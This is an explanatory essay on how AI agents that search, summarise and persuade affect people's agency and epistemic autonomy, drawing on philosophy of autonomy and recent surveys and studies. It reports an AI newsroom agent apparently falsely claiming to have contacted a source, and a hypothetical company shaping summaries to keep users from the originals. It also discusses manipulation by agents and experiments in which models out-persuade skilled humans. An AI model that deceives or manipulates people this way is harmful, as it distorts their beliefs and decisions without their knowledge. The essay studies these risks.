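# Human agency and autonomy when AI agents shape what society knows and believes

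## How do AI agents come to shape what a society knows?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account, with little human input. By 2026 people were using agents to search, summarise the results, write, and run errands online. Much of this work affects how people come to know things. Nobody has the time or training to check more than a small part of what they believe, so people rely on teachers, doctors, reporters and neighbours for the rest, both in forming their own beliefs and in making decisions together as a public. If agents take over part of that work, how much choice and control do people keep over what they come to believe and decide? Philosophers discuss this question in terms of agency (the capacity to set ends and act effectively on them) and autonomy (self-government).

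In an invented example, a town runs short of water most summers and must choose between building a new reservoir, repairing its leaking pipes and restricting household use. The council will decide after hearing from residents. One resident, who has a full-time job and no background in hydrology, asks her personal agent (an AI agent that reads, selects, writes or acts on behalf of one user) about the choice. Her agent reads the local news, which other agents wrote, and the town's online forum, where still more agents post for and against the reservoir on behalf of people she has never met. Personal agents already exist, and at least one entrepreneur has tried a local newsroom staffed by agents.

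### From a list of links to an agent

If the same resident had asked in 2015, she would have typed a few words into a search engine and received a ranked list of pages. The ranking would have mattered a good deal, but she would have chosen which pages to open, read them in their authors' words, and perhaps noticed that two of them disagreed about the cost of the reservoir. Like a search engine, a recommender system (the software that fills a social media feed) arranges material that other people made, but it does not need a question from her. It selects posts it predicts she will watch or click, so it may show her an angry video about hosepipe bans when she was not thinking about water.

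A chatbot writes new material. It answers the resident in a few paragraphs, with or without links, and then stops until she types again. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems may combine search, filtering, synthesis and presentation in a single interface, which gives people fewer occasions to judge how far to trust what they read. Their argument is theoretical, but the example supports it, because a reader who never opens the two pages cannot notice that they disagree.

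An agent keeps working when nobody is prompting it, and it can act as well as answer. Suppose the resident tells her agent to follow the water decision and make sure the council knows her view. Without further instructions, the agent might look up the council's calendar, read the minutes of each meeting as they appear, send her a summary every Friday and draft a letter before the consultation closes.

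Google sells a product that roughly fits this pattern, Gemini Spark. Aryan (2026), in *Google introduces personalised round-the-clock AI assistant Gemini Spark*, quotes Google's contrast between a reactive assistant, which answers only when prompted, and a partner "that gets real work done for you, even while you're sleeping". This is advertising, but the product's listed functions support the claim. According to Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you*, Spark keeps running in the cloud after the user shuts her laptop. It can monitor her email, scan her card statements for forgotten subscriptions and turn messy meeting notes into finished documents.

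"Little human input" can still include approving some actions. Adam Coimbra, who directs the Gemini app, told reporters that any sensitive action needs the user's confirmation, such as starting the browser, sending an email or deleting something. His examples did not include deciding which of forty council documents to mention in a summary, though that decision may well matter more than the email to what the resident comes to believe.

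Companies have quickly released rivals to Spark. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun lists Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots, Anthropic's Duet, SpaceX's Grok Bot and Microsoft's Copilot alongside it, and notes that agents which recently struggled to open a link now buy products and make reservations. The public has been slower to adopt agents. In a nine-country survey reported in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), 14% of respondents had used an AI agent for a real task in the past week, another 13% had tried one as an experiment, and 67% had not used one at all.

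Limited availability may hold those figures down. The full survey, in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Sharma (2026) reported on 24 July, in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*, that Google was opening Spark to more of its paying subscribers, but still not to anyone in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Nigeria. That excluded five of the nine surveyed countries.

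### Agents whose business is knowledge

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, defines an "epistemic AI agent" as one that can pursue epistemic goals autonomously, without sustained human input, and that actively shapes the epistemic environment outside itself. Epistemic goals are aims to do with knowledge, such as acquiring information, understanding something or avoiding error. The epistemic environment is what other people and machines are in a position to know. An agent that books a restaurant table has little effect on that environment.

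The second part of the definition avoids a philosophical dispute. In a narrow sense, exercising epistemic agency means reflecting on one's own beliefs and revising them, and scholars disagree about whether a machine has beliefs to revise. In a broader sense, it means changing things outside oneself, for instance by adding to a shared body of knowledge or shifting the standards by which people weigh evidence. Marchal and colleagues adopt the broader sense because, they argue, what matters for ethics and safety is how these systems affect people and other agents. This seems the right choice for a question about society, since a bad summary that leads the town to vote for the reservoir has much the same effect on the town whether or not the software believed it.

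The definition leaves a matter of degree unsettled, because whether a personal agent shapes the epistemic environment depends partly on the software and partly on how many people get information through it. An agent that summarises documents for one resident changes very little beyond her own view, but if the same product summarises the same documents in much the same way for every household, it changes what the town knows.

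Marchal and colleagues list nine sets of roles that such agents could fill. As journalists and forecasters, agents would gather and synthesise information in real time, and the public would learn about current events through them. Archivists would classify and reorganise stored knowledge, which would affect what later generations can find. In the town, an archivist agent might determine whether a study of a forgotten drought turns up when a councillor searches the records. Educators would design courses and learning paths. Influencers would run online personas with mass followings and could sway political attitudes.

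The paper's abstract says language models now "increasingly" function as epistemic agents, but its body mostly treats these roles as expected developments that depend on how much autonomy people grant the systems and how well they perform. The body's more cautious account is more accurate for most of the roles. But the paper notes that developers are already working on AI tutors, peer reviewers and scientists, and there has been at least one real trial of AI in the role of journalist.

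### Three positions in an information flow

An information flow is the path a claim takes from its source to the people who believe or reject it. An agent can stand between a person and her sources, produce the content that people read, serve as a source for other agents, or do all three.

Most people now encounter AI as an intermediary between them and their sources, usually without having sought it out. Simon reports that 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine during the previous week. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports a statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company is merging its AI summaries, conversational search mode and traditional search into one experience. A summary above a list of links is not strictly an agent, since it answers one query and stops, but it occupies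 the same position as a personal agent and has accustomed a great many people to reading a digest first.

Deliberate use is less common but growing fast. Across the countries in Simon's survey, 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. News is a small part of that. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on a different and more global survey, reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source of news. Among those who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% ask the chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is.

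People seem to use AI because it is convenient. Simon reports that 64% cite faster and easier answers as a main reason for using it, while just 21% say it gives them more reliable information than other sources. Yet 75% of those who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers.

It is harder to establish whether people who use chatbots for news still look at the sources. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of all respondents in 27 markets say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news story, against 19% from search engines. These figures are hard to compare directly because only about 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news. Dividing 4% by 9% suggests that somewhat under half of chatbot news users say they always or often click through, though the Institute warns that such answers may not match behaviour.

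Traffic records point to a gloomier conclusion. In May 2026, Google announced that it would give AI summaries more prominence in search. Truthout's *We’re Already Living Through Journalism’s Dystopian Future* reports that over the next three months, the American news site's readership from Google was down 54% on the year before. These figures count visits rather than relying on people's recollections, but they come from a single outlet that is campaigning against the change, and other causes may have contributed to the fall.

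Agents also produce news themselves. The same Truthout article describes The Dissent, a San Francisco website that called itself "an AI newsroom" with work "reported, edited, and produced by named agents". Its masthead carried biographies of the agents, including a neighbourhood reporter with a human name. Mission Local, a news outlet in the city, noted that the site mostly summarised what human journalists had published elsewhere. On one occasion, an agent does appear to have followed up a tip on Reddit and broken a story about a business closing. According to The San Francisco Standard, it also appears to have falsely claimed to have contacted the owner for comment. The site seemed to be down by the time Truthout wrote about it.

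Fully automated newsrooms are still unusual, but many ordinary newspapers publish some machine-written text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used an AI detector called Pangram to check 186,000 articles from the online editions of 1,500 American newspapers, published in the summer of 2025. The detector flagged about 9% of the articles as partly or fully AI-generated, with higher shares in smaller, local outlets and on topics such as weather and technology. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that 96.5% of the authors and 94% of the publishers had not disclosed the use of AI. Flagged articles were also 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain hallucinations, or claims made up by the model.

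The 9% figure comes from a detector, which makes mistakes and cannot distinguish a story an agent wrote alone from one that a reporter wrote and then partly edited with a chatbot. The figure therefore measures AI-written text and is weak evidence about agents. It is also more than a year old. For the invented town, though, the detail about small local outlets matters most, because only such an outlet will cover a small town's reservoir, and a resident would seldom find the story labeled as AI-written.

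Agents' remaining position, as sources for other agents, is the least visible to the public. Marchal and colleagues note that people now create entire encyclopedias and knowledge bases with language models. xAI's Grok model writes the articles in one of these, the online encyclopedia Grokipedia. Any agent that searches the open web can read them, just as other agents could read The Dissent's articles. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts commercial chatbots, which serve billions of users but do not influence one another over time, with agents, which are becoming networked actors. The paper describes a hypothetical case much like the town's forum, in which independent agents across the internet gather information, post content and negotiate, each for its own user. Lee, Bu and colleagues do not think this would amount to a society of agents, because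 it would have no shared rules.

Usage figures for this position are hard to find because surveys ask people what they have read, and people do not see what their agents have read. As a rough estimate, if the detector was right that 9% of the articles in the newspaper sample were partly or wholly machine-written, an agent that read ten articles picked at random from the sample would have about a 61% chance (1 − 0.91¹⁰) of reading at least one of them. The chance would be higher for an agent that read only small local papers.

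All three positions can occur as a single claim spreads. Suppose an engineer in the town measures leakage in one old district during a dry month and reports that the pipes there lose a third of their water. A news agent writes up the report but leaves out the district and the month. An agent in the forum quotes the article in an argument against the reservoir. The resident's personal agent finds the figure in the news and again in the forum, and tells her that the town's pipes lose a third of its water. The news agent produced content for human readers and was a source for two other agents, while the personal agent stood between the resident and everything else. None of the agents lied, the engineer's report was online the whole time, and the resident was not careless by the ordinary standards of a busy person. But she now holds a false belief that bears directly on the council's choice.

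### How, and whether

People who worry about cases like this one tend to pursue one of two questions. The how question is how people should design and govern such agents, given that they will exist. The whether question is whether anyone should build or deploy such agents, or some kinds of them, at all. Marchal and colleagues address the how question when they set out properties that would make epistemic agents trustworthy, and so does a councillor who wants every news agent to link to the engineer's report. A neighbour who asks why the town should admit agents to its forum is raising the whether question, which the town can't answer by improving the links.

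## What would count as keeping one's agency and autonomy?

Suppose that for a year the resident's agent has read the council papers, the local news and the forum, and sent her a one-page summary every Friday. She no longer reads anything else about the town, and she is content with that. Philosophers who agree on these facts would still disagree about whether she has lost any agency or autonomy, because they disagree about what agency and autonomy require.

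### Gaining one and losing the other

Definitions of agency tend to emphasize an agent's effects on the world. In the collection *AI & Agency* by Newman, Birhane and colleagues (2019), the information scientist Osonde Osoba defines an agent as an entity that can cause change in its world in pursuit of its own goals. He adds that agency has nothing to do with independence, since some outside manipulation of agents is normal. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a profile of seven capacities, including representing the environment, planning and learning from feedback. One of the seven is autonomy, the capacity to exercise the other six without outside control. A person or system can therefore plan very well but have little autonomy.

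Autonomy here means personal autonomy, which people can show in any part of their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes it from moral autonomy, Kant's term for the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself.

The water decision shows how a person can have more agency but less autonomy, or the reverse. In March the resident has no view about the reservoir. Her agent's summaries lean against it because they draw on forum posts that do, and by June she opposes it. The agent drafts her letter, files it before the deadline and finds forty neighbours who agree with her, and the council drops the plan. She could never have managed this alone, so her agency has grown. But she took her goal from a slant she never noticed, so she is less autonomous than she was. A neighbour switches his agent off, spends six weekends reading engineering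 reports and comes to support the reservoir for reasons he can state and defend. He has formed his own judgement, but the consultation has closed by then, so he has no effect on the decision.

Some writers combine the two ideas. In *Agency in the Age of AI*, Swarup (2025) uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory to describe autonomous agency as the ability to choose one's own goals and make effective plans to achieve them. He suggests that an adversary could reduce a person's agency by blocking her actions, spoiling her planning, steering her desires, convincing her that what she wants is out of reach, damaging her ability to form true beliefs, or changing her surroundings so that only bad options remain. Swarup points out that all of this can also happen without an adversary. For example, the false figure about the town's leaking pipes damaged the resident's beliefs although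 nobody meant it to.

### Wanting to be the way one is

Many later accounts of autonomy start from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack a first-order desire. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the first-order desire that moves a person to act. A person has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will. Frankfurt calls a creature without any second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it to act.

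Frankfurt compared three drug addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to move him, so when he gives in, the craving moves him against his will. The wanton addict doesn't care which desire moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt held that the willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to, but that he still takes the drug freely, because he has made the desire his own.

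On this account, the resident has lost nothing if she wants to be someone who leaves her reading to an agent. This is true even if she could no longer manage without it, because she would then resemble the willing addict. But her contentment may only mean that she has never thought about it. In that case she is closer to the wanton, at least in her reading, and Frankfurt allowed that adults can be wanton to varying degrees.

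Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, instead distinguished what a person wants from what she values, meaning what she judges to be good. Someone who skips the council papers each Friday because she enjoys it, but believes that a citizen ought to read them, acts against her values. If the enjoyment is too strong for her to resist, Watson would say her action is unfree.

Frankfurt thought a person could have free will even if someone else was responsible for their having it. In a footnote, he supposed that another person had deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and concluded that both could be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. So if a company had designed the Friday page to make the resident fond of not reading, her fondness would still be her own as long as she endorsed it.

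Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher levels of desire can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination may have produced those desires too. Gerald Dworkin (1981) had already tried to address this problem in *The Concept of Autonomy*. He agreed with Frankfurt that an autonomous person identifies with what motivates her, but added that the process by which she comes to identify with it must meet certain procedural constraints. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning as examples of what these constraints rule out, and notes that a theory of this kind must specify them. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still lack autonomy.

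Dworkin later dropped the requirement of identification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, his revised view requires, among other things, the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires. In his 1988 book, *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy*, he accepted that an autonomous person might decide to live at another's command. The resident passes this test if she can still ask whether she wants her reading done this way, and can change it if she doesn't. Nothing in the case shows that she has lost that capacity, though she has few occasions to use it when a summary doesn't indicate what it omits.

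### How she came to be content

Christman's account of autonomy in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* centres on how a person's traits developed. He requires competence, which includes rationality, self-control and access to minimally accurate information. He also requires that a person's traits be her own, meaning that she would not feel deeply alienated from a trait if she reflected on it in light of how it developed. Being alienated from a trait means wanting to reject, resist and change it. She need not endorse the trait wholeheartedly, and could regard a habit with ironic acceptance and still meet this requirement.

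Christman describes a woman who remains devoted to revolutionary activities only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If learning this would make her disavow her devotion, her autonomy is in question. Her autonomy depends on how she would feel about the devotion if she knew its origin, not on how she feels about the origin itself. Similarly, a person can think her upbringing was too strict and still accept how she turned out.

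Two invented histories for the resident show what this adds. In one, she compared the summaries with the council papers for three months, found them fair, and stopped checking because she had children to look after. If a friend reminded her of this, she wouldn't mind. In the other, the company tested several versions of the summary on her and found that she stayed subscribed longest when the summary left out anything that might send her to the original papers. If she learned of that, she might well feel used and want her old habits back. She is equally content in both histories, but on Christman's account she loses autonomy only in the second.

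The same test applies to her opinions. She would drop her belief about the leaking pipes at once if she learned what the engineer had measured.

Christman's test becomes less reliable as the influence gets deeper. An agent that has supplied all the resident's reading for years has also shaped her idea of a fair summary, so she might review the whole history and see nothing wrong. Christman anticipates this problem by requiring that the imagined reflection be free of factors that guarantee its result, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions. But he concedes that the condition needs refining, because everyone's self-reflection is systematically distorted in some ways. Somebody therefore has to decide which distortions matter, and the resident's own reaction cannot settle that.

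Reflection also has drawbacks, as Christman acknowledges. He describes a person who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of her relationship. Even if she has decided to stay, the announcement may shake her partner badly. Similarly, a resident who audited her agent every evening would lose much of the benefit of having one. This is a good reason to ask only whether she would still rely on the agent if she reflected on it, rather than require her to reflect constantly.

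### Other people, options and power

Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman look for autonomy mainly in a person's attitudes and how she formed them, while other philosophers think it also depends on her circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people have traditionally associated autonomy with independence, so some feminists resisted treating it as a value. The essays in *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, mostly keep autonomy as a value but reject the picture of a self-sufficient individual. On a modest version of this view, social relations help cause autonomy, because parents, teachers and friends help people learn to form and trust their own judgements. On a stronger version, autonomy partly consists in having a certain standing among other people, or in regarding oneself as competent and worthy of being heard.

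Someone who holds the modest view would ask how a year of summaries has affected the resident's confidence. If she now thinks that council papers are for cleverer people, she has lost something, and her contentment may be a sign of that loss. Someone who holds the stronger view would also ask how the council treats her. If its staff use their own agent to answer her agent's letters, and no councillor ever considers what she thinks, she may have lost her standing without noticing.

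Abeba Birhane, in the collection by Newman and colleagues, treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on social position. More privileged people can more easily overrule an algorithm's decisions about them. A retired lawyer could give up her agent and read the minutes herself, while the resident has a full-time job and no time to read them.

Requirements of this kind can become condescending. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have judged members of oppressed groups non-autonomous for failing to meet some criterion, and it would be unpleasant to tell a busy, contented woman that she does not govern herself. In *Autonomy's Substance*, Freyenhagen defends demanding accounts of autonomy, at least for liberal societies, by arguing that the test is whether reasonable people could accept the values these accounts imply. By that test, requiring that she be able to get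 an answer from her council seems fair, but requiring that she want to read the minutes herself would be much harder to defend.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), described the autonomous person as part author of her own life. She needs suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. To illustrate what an adequate range requires, Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit with enough food to survive, who can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later, and a woman on an island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so that all her decisions concern staying alive. Neither is autonomous, even though both make choices all day. The options must also differ from one another. Raz observed that hundreds of identical houses offer no real choice compared with a flat in town and a house in the suburbs.

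Raz could regard the resident's decision to delegate as a good use of her autonomy. But he would see a loss of autonomy if the alternatives had disappeared. This could happen if the newspaper closed for lack of readers, the council published its papers only as a data feed for software, and ten competing agents all drew on the same two sources. She could then change agents every week and still have no real choice about how to learn about the reservoir. Her contentment would not make up for this, just as cheerfulness would not give the man in the pit more options. The difficulty with Raz's account is that somebody has to judge how many options are adequate and which are worth having.

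Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives a reason for concern even when the agent works well and the resident has thought carefully about using it. Pettit argued that freedom is the absence of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning without being forced to respect the other's interests and opinions. In the standard example, a kindly master never interferes with his slave but could at any moment, so the slave lives by his permission. But a law can interfere with citizens without dominating them if they have effective ways to contest it.

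Suppose the AI agent has never misled the resident, and she would approve of every step by which she came to rely on it. The company that runs it can still change what next Friday's page leaves out, without telling her or answering to anyone. On Pettit's account, that power makes her less free whether or not the company ever uses it. He required a dominating party to be an agent, such as a person or a corporate body, so the company qualifies. It is less clear whether the software itself could dominate her.

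This seems to condemn too much, since a surgeon, a bus driver or a newspaper editor could also harm her. Pettit can reply that laws, courts and professional bodies restrain these people and give their victims some redress. If an editor slanted the reservoir story, the whole town would also see it, whereas only the resident sees her Friday summary. I expect abuses through a personal agent to be much harder to detect, which makes Pettit's concern stronger for personal agents than for newspapers.

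### Relying on what one cannot check

Most of these accounts were written with desires and ways of life in mind, but the resident depends on her agent mainly for beliefs. Frankfurt's idea does not easily apply to beliefs. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) considers the proposals that a belief is a person's own if she desires to have it, or if she desires that it guide her actions, and finds neither very plausible. The resident may want to believe that mending the pipes will be enough, but wanting this does not make the belief a product of her own judgement. Epistemic autonomy, or governing one's own beliefs, must depend more on a person's reasons and on whom she trusts.

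*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that the traditional ideal of a rational person who thinks for herself is unrealistic and leads to worse beliefs. Suppose an expert has good reasons to believe a claim and a layperson does not. The layperson may still have good reasons to believe that the expert does. These reasons are evidence that the expert has carried out the inquiry the claim requires, but they are not evidence for the claim itself, since the case for it is no stronger once the layperson has heard of the expert. Hardwig held that they are enough to make the layperson's belief in the claim rational, even if the layperson could never understand the expert's evidence.

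His main argument is that the alternative is absurd. If people could rationally believe only what they had evidence for themselves, a very large share of beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more. Anyone who tried to be independent about everything would end up with beliefs he calls "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested".

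Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was obtained. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the real knower is the community rather than any individual in it.

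The argument is weakest on how B identifies the expert. Hardwig admits that a layperson can expose only the more obvious quacks, and that checking one expert by asking others just makes the layperson depend on more experts. If B cannot tell good experts from bad ones, his true beliefs may owe more to luck than to reason. Hardwig replies that even a lesser expert's opinion will be better than the layperson's own. That is convincing for medicine in a country that licenses its doctors, but much less so where anyone can claim expertise. Philosophers have kept working on the problem. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014), for example, proposes a way this kind of trust can ground justified belief and knowledge.

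Hardwig also claimed that a layperson may raise objections but must let the expert judge them. In his view, a layperson can rationally refuse to defer mainly for reasons to do with the expert personally, such as bias, lying or protecting colleagues. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) uses the AIDS activist group ACT-UP as a counterexample, arguing that even marginalised groups can successfully challenge credentialed experts in highly technical domains. It adds that this probably takes a lot of organisation and hard work and is possible only within a very restricted scope. The case weakens Hardwig's rule about objections but is little help to one resident acting alone.

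In his argument about relying on experts, Hardwig insisted that a sound chain of trust must end with someone who has the necessary evidence. The resident's chain ends with a competent engineer, but nobody has evidence for what she believes about the pipes, because a news agent changed the claim on its way to her. People who pass on claims sometimes change them too. But if she relies on an AI agent, she needs reason to think that it picks good sources and passes on their claims unchanged.

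She also needs some reason to think the agent has done the relevant inquiry. With a doctor, she can rely on his licence, the hospital's decision to employ him, and colleagues who would notice gross errors. Hardwig also counted on peers, saying that those who are biased or act in bad faith "will be found out". She has fewer such guarantees with an agent, and many users do not seem to be looking for any. In the survey reported by Simon, far more people chose AI for speed and ease than for reliability, though Hardwig did not have convenience in mind as a reason to trust someone.

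In other respects an agent may be easier to assess than a doctor. The resident can ask it a hundred questions to which she already knows the answers, or ask it to show the passage that supports each claim. So Hardwig's argument can justify relying on an agent with a good record on similar questions and a traceable chain of sources, but not relying on one merely because it writes like an expert.

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) makes a bolder claim, that a person can govern herself by deferring to someone else. Zagzebski starts from the point that nobody can prove her own faculties are reliable without using them, so anyone who wants the truth has to trust them to some extent. A conscientious person, who uses her faculties as well as she can, will notice that other people have the same faculties and the same concern for truth, so it would be inconsistent to trust only herself.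 She may also judge that she is more likely to reach the truth, or a belief that survives her own reflection, by believing what a certain person believes than by working it out alone. If so, Zagzebski argues, she should take that person's belief as a reason that replaces her own reasons, rather than adding it to them. Zagzebski adapted this idea from Raz's theory of political authority. Deference remains a form of self-government because the person's own conscientious judgement supports it.

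Critics worry that if the resident has set her own reasons aside, she may not notice when the authority makes an outrageous claim. Zagzebski can answer that setting reasons aside does not mean forgetting them, and that a conscientious person can always withdraw her trust on further reflection. I think this answer works for someone who defers to her doctor about one illness, since she can still draw on her symptoms, her friends and other reading. It works badly for the resident, because everything she knows about the water decision comes from her agent and she has almost nothing independent to check it against.

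The argument from self-trust also fits AI agents poorly, because it relies on other people being like oneself. Even if an agent has beliefs, it would be bold to say that it cares about the truth. The comparison of likely accuracy still applies to agents, but it would equally justify relying on a good thermometer. Accuracy may be all the resident needs for questions of fact. To judge which plan the town should choose, she also needs reasons she can give her neighbours, and an accurate instrument does not supply them unless it shows how it reached its answer. Christman argues that political legitimacy depends on citizens giving such reasons.

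### Dependence without loss

Together these accounts suggest five conditions under which the resident could depend on her agent without losing agency or autonomy:

1. She has real options: other worthwhile ways to learn about the town, which differ in more than name.
2. Her reasons are undistorted: neither the information she receives nor her liking for the arrangement results from manipulation or from other influence she would reject if she understood it.
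3. She can check: she, or someone she has good reason to trust, can trace a claim back to whoever has the evidence.
4. She can leave: she can stop using the agent or replace it at a cost she can bear.
5. No one has unaccountable power over the channel: whoever can change what the agent selects must answer for it to the people who rely on it.

Hardly any of the philosophers discussed here would accept the whole list, and Frankfurt's account requires none of it. For Frankfurt, it is enough that the willing addict endorses his desire, even though he has no alternative and no way out, and it would not matter if somebody else had arranged his condition. Anyone who can't believe that endorsement is enough in the resident's case has a reason to require more.

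Christman's account supports the demand for undistorted reasons. It also supports part of the demand for an exit, since he says an autonomous person must be able to change traits she feels alienated from. He would not require a wide range of options or freedom from unaccountable power in themselves. A narrow range of options or the presence of unaccountable power would matter to him if it impaired a person's competence, or if learning about it would turn her against the arrangement.

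Hardwig would reject the ability to check as a condition if it required the resident to assess the evidence herself, so the condition allows someone else to do it for her. Zagzebski would add that once the resident has rightly accepted an authority, second-guessing each of its claims is a mistake. On both views she still needs some grounds for choosing the source, and she can hardly have those if nobody can check it.

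The condition about options comes from Raz, and his requirement of independence supports the condition about undistorted reasons. But he was concerned mainly with actual coercion and manipulation, so he could regard unused power as compatible with autonomy, while Pettit could not. Pettit would welcome options and exits because they weaken the company's hold over the resident, but he would not accept them as substitutes for accountability, because whichever company the resident chose would still have unaccountable power over them.

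Relational theorists would be more likely to call the list too short. The resident can delete her agent in a minute, but if by then she doubts that she could follow a council paper and knows nobody who still reads them, many of these theorists would say that she cannot meaningfully leave.

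## When does an agent's influence become manipulation?

Suppose a group that wants the reservoir sets up an agent to talk to residents online. The agent spends ten minutes answering one resident's objections, politely and with plenty of figures, and she moves from mild opposition to mild support. She may have learned something. Or the group may have manipulated her, meaning that it changed her mind by bypassing her judgement rather than giving her reasons. If so, she no longer meets the condition that her reasons be undistorted, though a survey would record the same change of opinion either way.

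Some safety testers treat persuasion and manipulation together. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report, gives a single definition of "persuasion and manipulation" and treats a significant shift in opinion as a sign of success at both. The definition singles out opaque or unfair influence, often against the target's interests, as especially important but doesn't require it. This measure would therefore count a good geography teacher's lessons as successful manipulation. Legislators need a finer distinction if they want to ban manipulative AI without banning good arguments.

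### Three accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Nearly everyone shares some of these weaknesses, such as giving too much weight to whatever they heard first. Others, such as loneliness, affect a particular person at a particular time. The influence has to be hidden because a person who notices it can take it into account. A robber, by contrast, wants his victim to understand the threat. On this account, an agent would manipulate the resident if it learned that she worries about her children's health late in the evening and saved its remarks about tap water for then.

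Some manipulation seems to happen in plain sight. When a mother sighs that she will be alone again at Christmas, her son may know exactly what she is doing and go home anyway. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is sometimes open and is distinguished by carelessness. The manipulator picks whatever method works and does not care whether it shows the other person any real reasons.

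Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Sunstein (2016), in *The Ethics of Influence*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Subliminal advertising is the usual example. This account seems to include harmless influences that involve no deliberation, such as a cheerful tone of voice. It also seems to exclude a salesman who knows that a customer reasons well and gives her a carefully misleading selection of facts so that she will reason her way to the wrong car.

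*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions can each go wrong. A belief can fail to fit the evidence, and fear can be out of proportion to the danger. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions go wrong by the manipulator's own standards, so a neighbour who spreads his sincere but mistaken panic about the water supply is not manipulating anyone. Shakespeare's Iago is manipulating Othello, because he knows that Desdemona is faithful and works to make Othello jealous. A mother manipulates her son if she tries to make him feel guiltier than she thinks he should. The account therefore covers both open manipulation and the kind a clever salesman uses, but it relies on intentions, and although the people who build or instruct an AI agent have them, it is doubtful whether the agent does.

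### How far AI can move people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, describes three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant in the main conditions discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers told the model which side to argue, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. In the average condition, talking to the model moved people 9.4 points towards its side. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed.

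GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message it had written. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

These experiments had no human persuaders, so they could not show whether a skilled person would have done as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants in the attitude experiments discussed one of ten policy proposals by text, without knowing whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The table gives each human group's effect relative to that control, and AI's lead over the group, in percentage points.

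| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople recruited at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Most of these people had good reason to try hard, since the best performer in each group except the random laypeople won £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Forty-three of them then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that could show what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose by about one point, which could easily have been chance.

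AI also raised more money than the canvassers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for years. Compared with the control conversation, AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

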